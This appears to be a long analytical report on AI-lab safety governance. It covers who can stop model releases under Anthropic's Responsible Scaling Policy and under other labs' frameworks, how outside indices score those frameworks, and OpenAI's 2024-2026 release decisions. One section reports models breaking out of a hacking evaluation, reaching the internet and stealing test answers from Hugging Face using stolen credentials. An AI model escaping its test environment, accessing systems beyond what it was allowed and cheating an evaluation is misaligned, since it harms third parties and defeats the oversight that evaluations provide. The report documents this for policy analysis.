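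Anthropic does not state in the policy who appoints the RSO, who can remove her or who she reports to. She probably has a full veto if only the board can remove her, but not if the chief executive can replace her alone, because he could then get the second signature from her successor. Even then, she would have some bargaining power, since replacing her in the middle of a dispute would be awkward: employees would notice and the directors would ask why.

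The policy also does not bar the RSO from holding another senior post. An RSO who also runs research or a product would have a reason to want Alder released on time. But she would also have more standing with the chief executive than a full-time compliance officer, so a ban would have a drawback. Anthropic is much stricter about the outside reviewers of a Risk Report, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. The RSO has far more influence over a release, yet can hold shares whose value depends on it.

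### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, influences releases mainly through the board. It elects four of the seven directors, a majority that could replace the chief executive, but doing so would be a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week.

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives the Trust some more immediate rights. Anthropic must brief it regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses, and must consult it before the board approves a change to the policy. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the Trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's published history of the policy. Under version 3.0, the company only had to consult the Trust on that choice.

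The Trust's approval is mandatory only when an argument from marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The board and the Trust must then both approve the Risk Report, and Anthropic must describe how its rivals' abilities and safeguards compare with its own, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If Alder's launch depended on the manager's point that a rival already gives novices as much help, the chief executive and the RSO would also need the Trust's consent. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, which doesn't require any outside body to agree. The Trust's consent is especially valuable because two Anthropic executives sit on the company's board.

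The check depends on someone admitting that the argument played a major role. The manager's point could persuade everyone in a meeting, and the report could then rest on the 97% filter and the small number of likely attackers. Anthropic does not say who decides how large a role an argument played. The Trust would receive the report and the internal feedback afterwards and could object, but Alder might already be on sale by then.

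### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic aims to have outside experts review all its Risk Reports and publish their comments. It requires a review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not tell whether to agree with its conclusions. A highly capable model is one over the threshold for automated research. The RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much. This is one of the few decisions by the RSO that have a definite effect without the chief executive's agreement.

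The first condition may now apply. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy just before its share listing. It also cites CASRAI, a research administration organisation, which found that by 10 November Anthropic had changed its prospectus from saying that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development to saying that it "has met" it.

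Anthropic had rewritten this threshold twice since February. In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By version 3.4, the company had specified that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if AI tools alone sustained it. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it had found hard to define. Repeatedly redefining a threshold as models approach it invites suspicion, but if the report from November is right, Anthropic still crossed it under the new wording.

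Even a mandatory review may not affect a launch. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the RSO will normally have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust look at a report, and may require this later. The reviewers can publish criticism of the company but cannot stop a launch.

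### Reporting a breach

An engineer who thinks Anthropic has launched Alder in breach of the policy can report it under her own name or anonymously. She can choose between several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If her complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. Without this rule, the RSO's fifth duty would put the RSO in charge of complaints about herself.

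Anthropic must investigate promptly, correct a confirmed breach and protect the engineer from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. Anthropic must promptly tell the board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and "may" tell the public. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

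AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI, examined the separate document governing these reports and found that research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the channel. It cautioned that the document is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other kinds of misconduct fall under policies that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic has since added more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

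Employees can only report what they can see. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised the full Risk Report to all staff with regular security clearance. Version 3.4 guarantees it to at least 200 employees and gives the others a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic thought some details had become too sensitive to share so widely.

Under Anthropic's rules, launching a model that an employee considers too dangerous is not a breach if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) followed the procedure. The outside firm that checks Anthropic's compliance about once a year also reviews procedure, not "substantive outcomes". The lapses Anthropic has published have been procedural too. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the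 lapses posed minimal risk.

### From a promise to pause to a plan

The promises the RSO enforces have changed more than the post has. Anthropic (2023) built the first version of the policy around AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, with each level requiring stricter safeguards than the one before. The promise to pause covered both training and deployment, and Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

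Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that equally dangerous models at other companies should not lower the level assigned to its own, because this could lead to a "race to the bottom". However, it said it might loosen its rules after consulting governments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

In 2023, the RSO had no listed power to approve releases. She reported to the board and the Trust each quarter and had to point out any deficiencies. Version 2.2, the last text before the 2026 rewrite, gave her the power to approve releases. She could also act alone to order a full assessment of a model that did not automatically need one, or to limit further training of a model just below a threshold. Neither of these solo powers appears in version 3.4.

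| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | Use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model; pause training if security is inadequate | Delay in two defined situations; otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| A rival has weaker safeguards | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Might lower the required safeguards | Can count towards a decision, with board and Trust approval if it plays a major role |
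| The RSO's part in a release | Reports on compliance | Approves with the chief executive | Approves with the chief executive |
| The board and the Trust | Receive test results promptly and a report each quarter | Receive the decision before the company goes ahead | Receive the decision promptly after approval |

Version 2.2 still had a firm rule for missing safeguards. If Alder had already been released, Anthropic would have had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance or replace Alder with a weaker model. In the worst case, a security failure could have required the company to delete the weights.

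Yet Anthropic had already begun to retreat from its position on rivals. In another footnote, it wrote that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. In that case, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic also narrowed the safeguards for its third safety level shortly before activating that level in May 2025. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, no longer required the company to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders at that level. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, so the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is a reminder that a company can meet a standard by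 changing it. The RSO and the chief executive propose such changes, and the board approves them.

Version 3.0 replaced the lists of controls for future safety levels with the two columns of company plans and industry recommendations. It also introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of these goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons filters in October 2026, almost three months early.

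### The argument over pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite in a blog post of 24 February. It argued that the old policy had partly worked, because it had pushed the company to build better filters and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But it said three developments had made the old promise hard to keep.

The thresholds in Anthropic's rules turned out to be vague in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests could not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had appeared by the time it ended. The company applied the safeguards as a precaution, but it could not persuade others to do the same with such uncertain evidence.

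Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

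In the new policy, Anthropic adds the argument that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It reasons that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

The reasoning depends on Anthropic's presence at the frontier doing more good than harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that it does, because other companies copy a responsible leader's practices to attract recruits and customers. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, thinks the harm is greater. Techkoll quotes his charge that Anthropic is the company most to blame for taking risks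 with AI that improves itself. If Tegmark is right, a pause by Anthropic would slow the whole race somewhat, and the case for staying in it is much weaker.

Critics of the rewrite, including the blog Tech Trenches, also object to the loss of the promise itself. Anthropic made the promise in 2023 knowing that it had competitors. A commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the developer most, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached that point. Every other developer could also argue that stopping alone is futile. They might all carry on, each waiting for the others to stop, even if they would all prefer a general pause.

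The change also affects the RSO. Under the first version, she could have told the chief executive that Alder's safeguards were not ready and that the company had publicly promised to wait. Now she would often have to persuade him that waiting is wise, which is harder when a rival is about to launch. But a rule the company could not meet would have given her little protection, because the board might well have amended the policy rather than stop indefinitely.

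Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But he also thinks the industry must slow down, and proposes laws to limit its speed. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November shows that the company can tolerate a short unilateral delay. It is weaker evidence that the company could tolerate an open-ended pause, which the first version might have required.

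### Appendix A: promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some of the old promise in conditional form. In an appendix to version 3.4, it commits itself to act in three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
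- **All the competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's measure is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

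The commitments partly address the critics' complaint. If several companies made similar commitments and could verify one another's safeguards, none would have to go first. Anthropic has at least announced what would make it cooperate.

However, the first two situations leave a large gap between them. If one competitor has a comparable model and poor safeguards, Anthropic is neither safely ahead nor competing only with careful rivals, so neither promise to delay applies. This is the case that its collective-action argument describes, and perhaps the most likely one, given how close the leading companies are. The burden of proof also favours carrying on, because Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before a commitment takes effect and admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met.

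Both promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, those over the threshold for automated research. Alder is dangerous because it helps novices with biology, so neither promise would cover it. Anthropic reportedly told investors that a model had met the research threshold by November 2026. The promises would cover such a model, but Anthropic would still have to establish that one of the two situations existed.

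Anthropic can always choose to delay. It has stated this in the policy since version 3.1, after readers found version 3.0 unclear on the point. It now writes that it "would strongly consider" a pause in cases the appendix does not cover. In those cases the RSO can still withhold her approval, but she has to justify the delay on the merits of the particular model.

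## How other companies assign responsibility, and how the frameworks score

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have each published a framework, but none explicitly gives a risk officer the power to stop a release that senior executives want. Four of the companies revised their frameworks in 2026. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) dates from February and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from 17 April. Meta replaced an older document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). xAI's latest version took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026). Amazon does not appear to have revised its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which is undated.

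The five differ mainly in how clearly they identify the people who decide.

| Company | Who assesses the model | Who decides on a release | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed | "The appropriate governance function" | Not stated, beyond "escalation procedures" |
| Microsoft | Internal evaluators and qualified outsiders | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Any employee, anonymously if they wish |
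| Meta | Staff from several disciplines; the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then set the risk level | The Chief AI Officer or, in one passage, either of the two | Employees, through a reporting procedure that Meta is still developing |
| Amazon | An evaluation team, with outside testers | "Senior leadership" | The evaluation team reports dangerous results, but has no stated right to object |
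| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Employees can escalate incidents |

### Google DeepMind's unnamed approvers

When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, staff develop safeguards, test them and assess the residual risk. At the higher thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, they must also write a safety case. The company can launch the model only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk.

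This rule is stricter than OpenAI's, which lets leadership launch without waiting for its advisers. If Alder, the invented model with the leaky filter, belonged to Google DeepMind, the governance function could keep it off the market by declining to accept the risk. But Google DeepMind does not disclose who belongs to this body or who appoints them. The body's approval adds little if its members are the executives who want to sell Alder.

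The section on governance, new in this version, is three sentences long. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but does not give the definitions. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the company for still relying on internal judgement. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) adds that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. This forum is probably the governance function in question, but its name does not show whether a safety specialist who sits on it could block a release that every other member supports.

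Whoever the approvers are, they have a lot of room for judgement. They can consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them, so the manager's point about the rival's model would be a legitimate reason to launch Alder. At Anthropic, the board and an outside trust must agree if that argument plays a major role, but Google DeepMind has no such step. Google DeepMind also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

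### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft gives the final decision to the "Executive Officers" responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. This separates the decision somewhat from the people who built the model. Evaluators first rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each dangerous ability. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft adds safeguards until it falls to medium or low. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating that far.

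The executives then receive the test results and a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must include arguments that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. Microsoft also makes the executives responsible for checking that staff prepared the recommendation in good faith. Microsoft does not describe a recommendation against deployment or specify who writes the recommendation. An evaluator who thought Alder's filter was too weak would have no set place in the recommendation to record her dissent, though she could use Microsoft's anonymous reporting channel.

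Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, whose only stated task in the framework is to review changes to it before the company adopts them. Microsoft does not say whether this officer is also one of the deciding executives, or a delegate, and so could stop a launch. Internal auditors and the board oversee the whole process.

At Amazon, the evaluation team must report any model that exceeds a capability threshold to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president whose team developed it. The senior vice president presumably wants the model to succeed, so it helps that two people from other departments get the same report. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and reviews the evidence that they work "as part of a go/no-go decision". Amazon does not define senior leadership, so the Chief Security Officer may have a voice in the decision or may only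 receive the report.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model over a threshold until it has appropriate safeguards. The people who decide whether to launch also decide whether the safeguards are appropriate, as at OpenAI.

### Meta's director and the director's boss

Of the five companies, only Meta names a post devoted to these risks and gives its holder a formal part in judging each model. The Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the risk assessments, the safeguards and the reports that Meta publishes with its models. Together with the Chief AI Officer, the Director decides whether a model's risk before safeguards is critical, high, or moderate or lower. If they rate the risk high, Meta may deploy the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate.

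The Director has much less power over the launch, and Meta describes that power in two ways. In its account of the decision process, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. In its section on accountability, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval.

Neither version gives the Director a veto. If either the Director or the Chief AI Officer can approve Alder, the Chief AI Officer can do so after the Director has refused. The Director could also approve a launch that the Chief AI Officer had doubts about, which would make launches easier. If only the Chief AI Officer's approval counts, the Director is an adviser.

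The Director therefore has the most influence earlier, when the risk level is set, because Meta gives that job to both the Director and the Chief AI Officer. Meta does not explain what happens if they disagree. A Director who insisted on rating Alder high would be arguing with the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the Director and is responsible for providing the Director's staff, money and computing power.

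Under the procedure Meta is developing for employees to report breaches, all reports ultimately go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director and an internal governance team. Meta does not mention a separate route for complaints about the Chief AI Officer, whereas Anthropic also sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

Meta also requires a risk review for new launches across the company, and the review must verify that the safeguards are in place. This could be an obstacle to releasing an unsafe model, but Meta does not say who conducts the review or whether they can refuse a launch.

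### xAI's risk owners

xAI uses the term "risk owners", but it does not identify them by name or post. They appear in its section on incident reporting, where the company makes them responsible for reducing the risks it has identified and for watching for critical incidents or imminent threats. xAI gives them no stated say over a release. It also says that it may temporarily shut down a system that is making harm more likely, without saying that a risk owner can order this.

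xAI has a strict rule for releases but doesn't say who applies it. It will develop or release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for safety. Its governance section is two sentences about internal structures, legal compliance and managing risk over a model's life. An xAI engineer with evidence that Alder's filter was too weak could not find out from the framework whom to persuade.

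xAI has also become less specific about its limits. In August 2025, it presented its framework as an outline of the "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures" that it might use (xAI, 2025). It issued new versions at the end of December 2025 and in June 2026. The latest refers to thresholds, risk tiers and benchmarks but gives no numerical limit for any of them.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

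Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, provide the most detailed comparison of AI safety frameworks. They derived 65 criteria from a model of risk management that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking, then scored twelve companies' frameworks on every criterion.

A score of 0% means the company does not mention the practice. A company gets 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one, 75% for a thorough one with minor gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on these dimensions, which average to 34%, the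 highest overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **20%** |
| **Best practice of all twelve combined** | **54%** | **75%** |

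The researchers deliberately chose a standard from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, and they accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. Anthropic's 34% therefore does not mean that it failed. The bottom row of the table, which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion, is a fairer target. A company that copied all its peers' best commitments would score 54%, three times the median.

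Governance has the largest gap between the typical company and this combined best practice, at 55 percentage points. The gap for analysing risks is only 22 points, because even the best efforts combined reach just 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some of the methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. Nobody knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will help cause a pandemic, but companies already know how to appoint an officer and write down her powers, so most companies' low governance scores are harder to excuse. The 75% for governance combines commitments from different companies, which might not all fit together in one.

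The researchers looked for an executive risk officer, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic received 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, the Emirati technology group G42 and the Canadian developer Cohere each received 25% because they mentioned a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies also scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

Cohere got 25% for a risk officer, but its framework had the lowest score both overall and for governance, so readers should not infer too much from a title. OpenAI is not among the four companies with credit for a risk officer, presumably because its framework does not mention the Head of Preparedness. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a post that a company describes only in a job advertisement does not count.

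In 2023, Schuett and colleagues had already included a chief risk officer among the practices in a survey asking experts how AI companies should manage their risks. Many of the 65 criteria cover practices that the survey found had broad support. The survey is evidence of what experts thought sensible in 2023, before most companies had a framework, but it does not show that a chief risk officer would change a release decision.

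### Why an owner is not an officer

A company can also earn credit for naming risk owners, and a good score for this can hide the fact that it has no one to challenge them. Suppose Alder's maker scores 75% for naming an owner for every risk, and this criterion carries a quarter of the weight for decision-making. The criterion then adds almost 19 percentage points to the company's decision-making score (0.75 × 25 = 18.75). The company would keep those points even if it had written nothing about who decides on a launch.

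Naming owners is still useful. The engineer in charge of Alder's filter can't say that fixing it was somebody else's job, and everyone knows whom to ask about it.

But he is a poor judge of his own work. An independent officer can ask whether he tested the filter against realistic attacks, and she can also read the reports from other safeguard owners. Five owners might each decide that their own shortfall is small, and only someone who reads all five reports would notice that Alder has five weak safeguards.

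An officer who depends on the executive who wants the launch, or who sees the results too late, could do little more than read the engineer's report. But if a company had an officer and no owners for its safeguards, she could object to the filter and find that nobody was responsible for improving it.

xAI has owners and no officer in its framework. Meta's Director combines the two roles, with responsibility for carrying out the safeguards and for assessing whether they are good enough, and reports to the executive who approves the launch. The Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, who earned the highest score in the study, also carries out the policy whose results she judges. A high score for documenting an officer is therefore compatible with limited independence.

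### How far to trust the scores

The study measures what companies promise, not what they do. A company with careful staff would score badly if its document were vague, and one that ignored its own excellent document would score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, and cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. They also checked whether a practice was present without judging its quality, so a company could get full marks for setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it.

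Scoring also involved judgement, since reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%. One researcher did the initial scoring for every governance criterion, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so others can check them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came second for governance. SaferAI's involvement may have produced a better framework, or just one that matched its own criteria.

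A difference of a few points, such as Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind, therefore means little. AI Lab Watch, a separate project that also considered companies' conduct and research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their own focus on explicit promises. Meta had made more detailed promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording.

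Several of the scores also describe documents that companies have since replaced. Anthropic's 75% for a risk officer applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which still gave the officer some powers to act alone. Meta might now earn some credit for its Director. Microsoft's score is probably less out of date, because none of the main changes the company listed in February 2026 concerns who decides on a release. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, but the percentages above come from the earlier study.

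### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a more recent assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F, using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June. The index covers Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but not Microsoft or Amazon. Grades for the companies with published frameworks changed only slightly from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), except for xAI's governance grade.

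| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Governance, December 2025 | Governance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C- | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D | F |

Three of the governance grade's four indicators are about whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who speak up. The fourth is about whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. These affect an officer whose superiors have overruled her, since she may need a safe way to tell someone else, but they do not show whether her superiors can overrule her if she tries to stop a release.

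Because the institute looks at conduct as well as policy, it found problems at Meta that Stelling and colleagues' method would have missed. Meta received reasonable marks for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, but the reviewers lowered its grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other cases.

The Index covers decision rights under safety frameworks, and its reviewers' comments are more informative than their grades. They credited Anthropic for its Responsible Scaling Officer and outside reviews. They criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommends removing. They found that Meta had given its board no power over deployment decisions. They thought xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory or oversight body, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".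 They graded xAI before it issued the June framework, but their criticism still applies because the new version does not name a decision-maker either.

Google DeepMind received the most direct advice about a risk officer. The institute wants the company to appoint one at executive level, arrange independent audits and make clear who has the authority to decide. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment independently of its executives.

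Anthropic's grade for its framework rose between the two editions, even though the company had weakened its promise to pause in that time. One reviewer thought that weakening it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reason for the higher grade is unclear because each published grade is an average, the reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Anthropic may have gained more from its new reports and external reviews than it lost by weakening the promise. The panel had also gained a new member, so the higher grade may just reflect who did the grading.

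The Index is also only partly independent of the SaferAI study. Its reviewers did their own scoring, but the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence to prepare the material the reviewers read. If SaferAI had overlooked a passage about an officer's powers, the reviewers could easily have missed it too. The agreement between the two assessments on Anthropic's lead is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

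The institute admits it often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. This matters most for Google DeepMind, whose Launch Review forum may refuse models regularly or may never have refused one. The company could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing who sits on the forum, how its members decide and whether an executive can overrule them.

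## OpenAI's release decisions, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 and 2025, employees and outside testers complained that OpenAI was rushing its safety tests to meet launch dates. In the summer of 2026, the company slowed work on its GPT-6 Astra model because of the model's hacking ability, and in September it withheld that model's successor. OpenAI published reasons for these decisions but did not name the people who made them.

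### Tests that had to fit a launch date

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to finish testing GPT-4o in about a week so that it could launch that May. Leaders had already chosen the date, and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One member of the preparedness team told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that it was not a good way to work. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

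OpenAI later rated GPT-4o a medium risk overall, and the 2023 framework let it release models at that level, so more time might have led to the same decision. But the company's leaders had already celebrated the launch, and anyone who had found a serious problem that week would have had to ask them to postpone it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months previously. Some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that was about to launch. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one said they had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

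Automation is a fair answer for tests that a company already knows how to run, but a weaker answer to the GPT-4 tester, because someone has to discover a dangerous ability before anyone can automate a test for it. Four days after the report, OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, in which testing starts with automated evaluations.

In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a watchdog group thought the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, had violated California's AI safety law. OpenAI said that it had complied, and that its safety report on the model had clarified ambiguous wording in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had therefore interpreted an unclear rule in a report on the model it was releasing, and its interpretation allowed the release.

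These episodes are evidence that testers were under pressure. They are weaker evidence about whether risk officers could stop a launch, because leadership is not known to have rejected a recommendation to delay in any of them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of how well they could attack software. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that it had switched off the usual filters against hacking for the test. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a service on the edge of the test environment to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test, and took them from its production database using stolen credentials and further flaws.

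Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it by the time OpenAI's staff contacted it. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI then shut down the prototype and encrypted it.

The harm came from an evaluation, the step in which a company is supposed to find out whether a model is dangerous, so a veto over launches would not have prevented it. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have stopped the attack, but it had deliberately left them off.

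OpenAI briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on the new security controls and accepted that they would slow research. It planned to review its findings with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) after finishing its investigation. The first controls therefore came before the SAG's formal review, which is sensible in an emergency but means that the review cannot have prompted them.

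### What stopped in August and what carried on

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for different lengths of time. The most important was reinforcement learning, which the company halted for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced a separate finding about Astra. It wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that internal tests and expert assessments had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

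| Work | What OpenAI did | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use internet tools | Stopped right after the July incident | Case by case, under tighter controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Stopped for two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held for longer | 28 August |
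| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Stopped from 7 August | As each project met the rules; a significant number had not by 18 August |
| Astra work that met the rules, including some training and testing | Continued | Did not stop |
| Some small experimental training runs | Held | Some were still on hold on 1 September |

The slowdown had begun before the finding on Astra. Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

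OpenAI has not been entirely consistent about why it acted. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026), although it said the incident had underlined the urgency. Two weeks later, it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its systems. The statements are compatible if OpenAI already wanted tighter security and the incident forced it to act sooner. Fortune called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

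### Whether this was the halt the framework required

Version 2 of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Whether it complied depends on when the duty to halt began and what was enough to end it.

The timing helps OpenAI's case on the first point. In August it said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, in the same announcement in which it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Read literally, the rule may never have applied, because OpenAI did not classify Astra as Critical until it had the safeguards. But under this reading, any company could avoid a halt by delaying the finding until its safeguards were ready. A rule meant to protect people during development has to cover the weeks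 when a company strongly suspects the danger but has not yet confirmed it.

If the duty began on 7 August, the word "specified" matters because a company can specify a safeguard well before building it. OpenAI listed new controls that same day, including isolated test environments, restrictions on network access and closer monitoring. If that list counted as a specification, OpenAI could continue any of its work, and it went further than the rule required by stopping projects until they met the controls.

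If the list was too vague to count, the Astra work that continued was a breach. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks since the incident. This suggests the company was still working out the standard while some training and testing continued.

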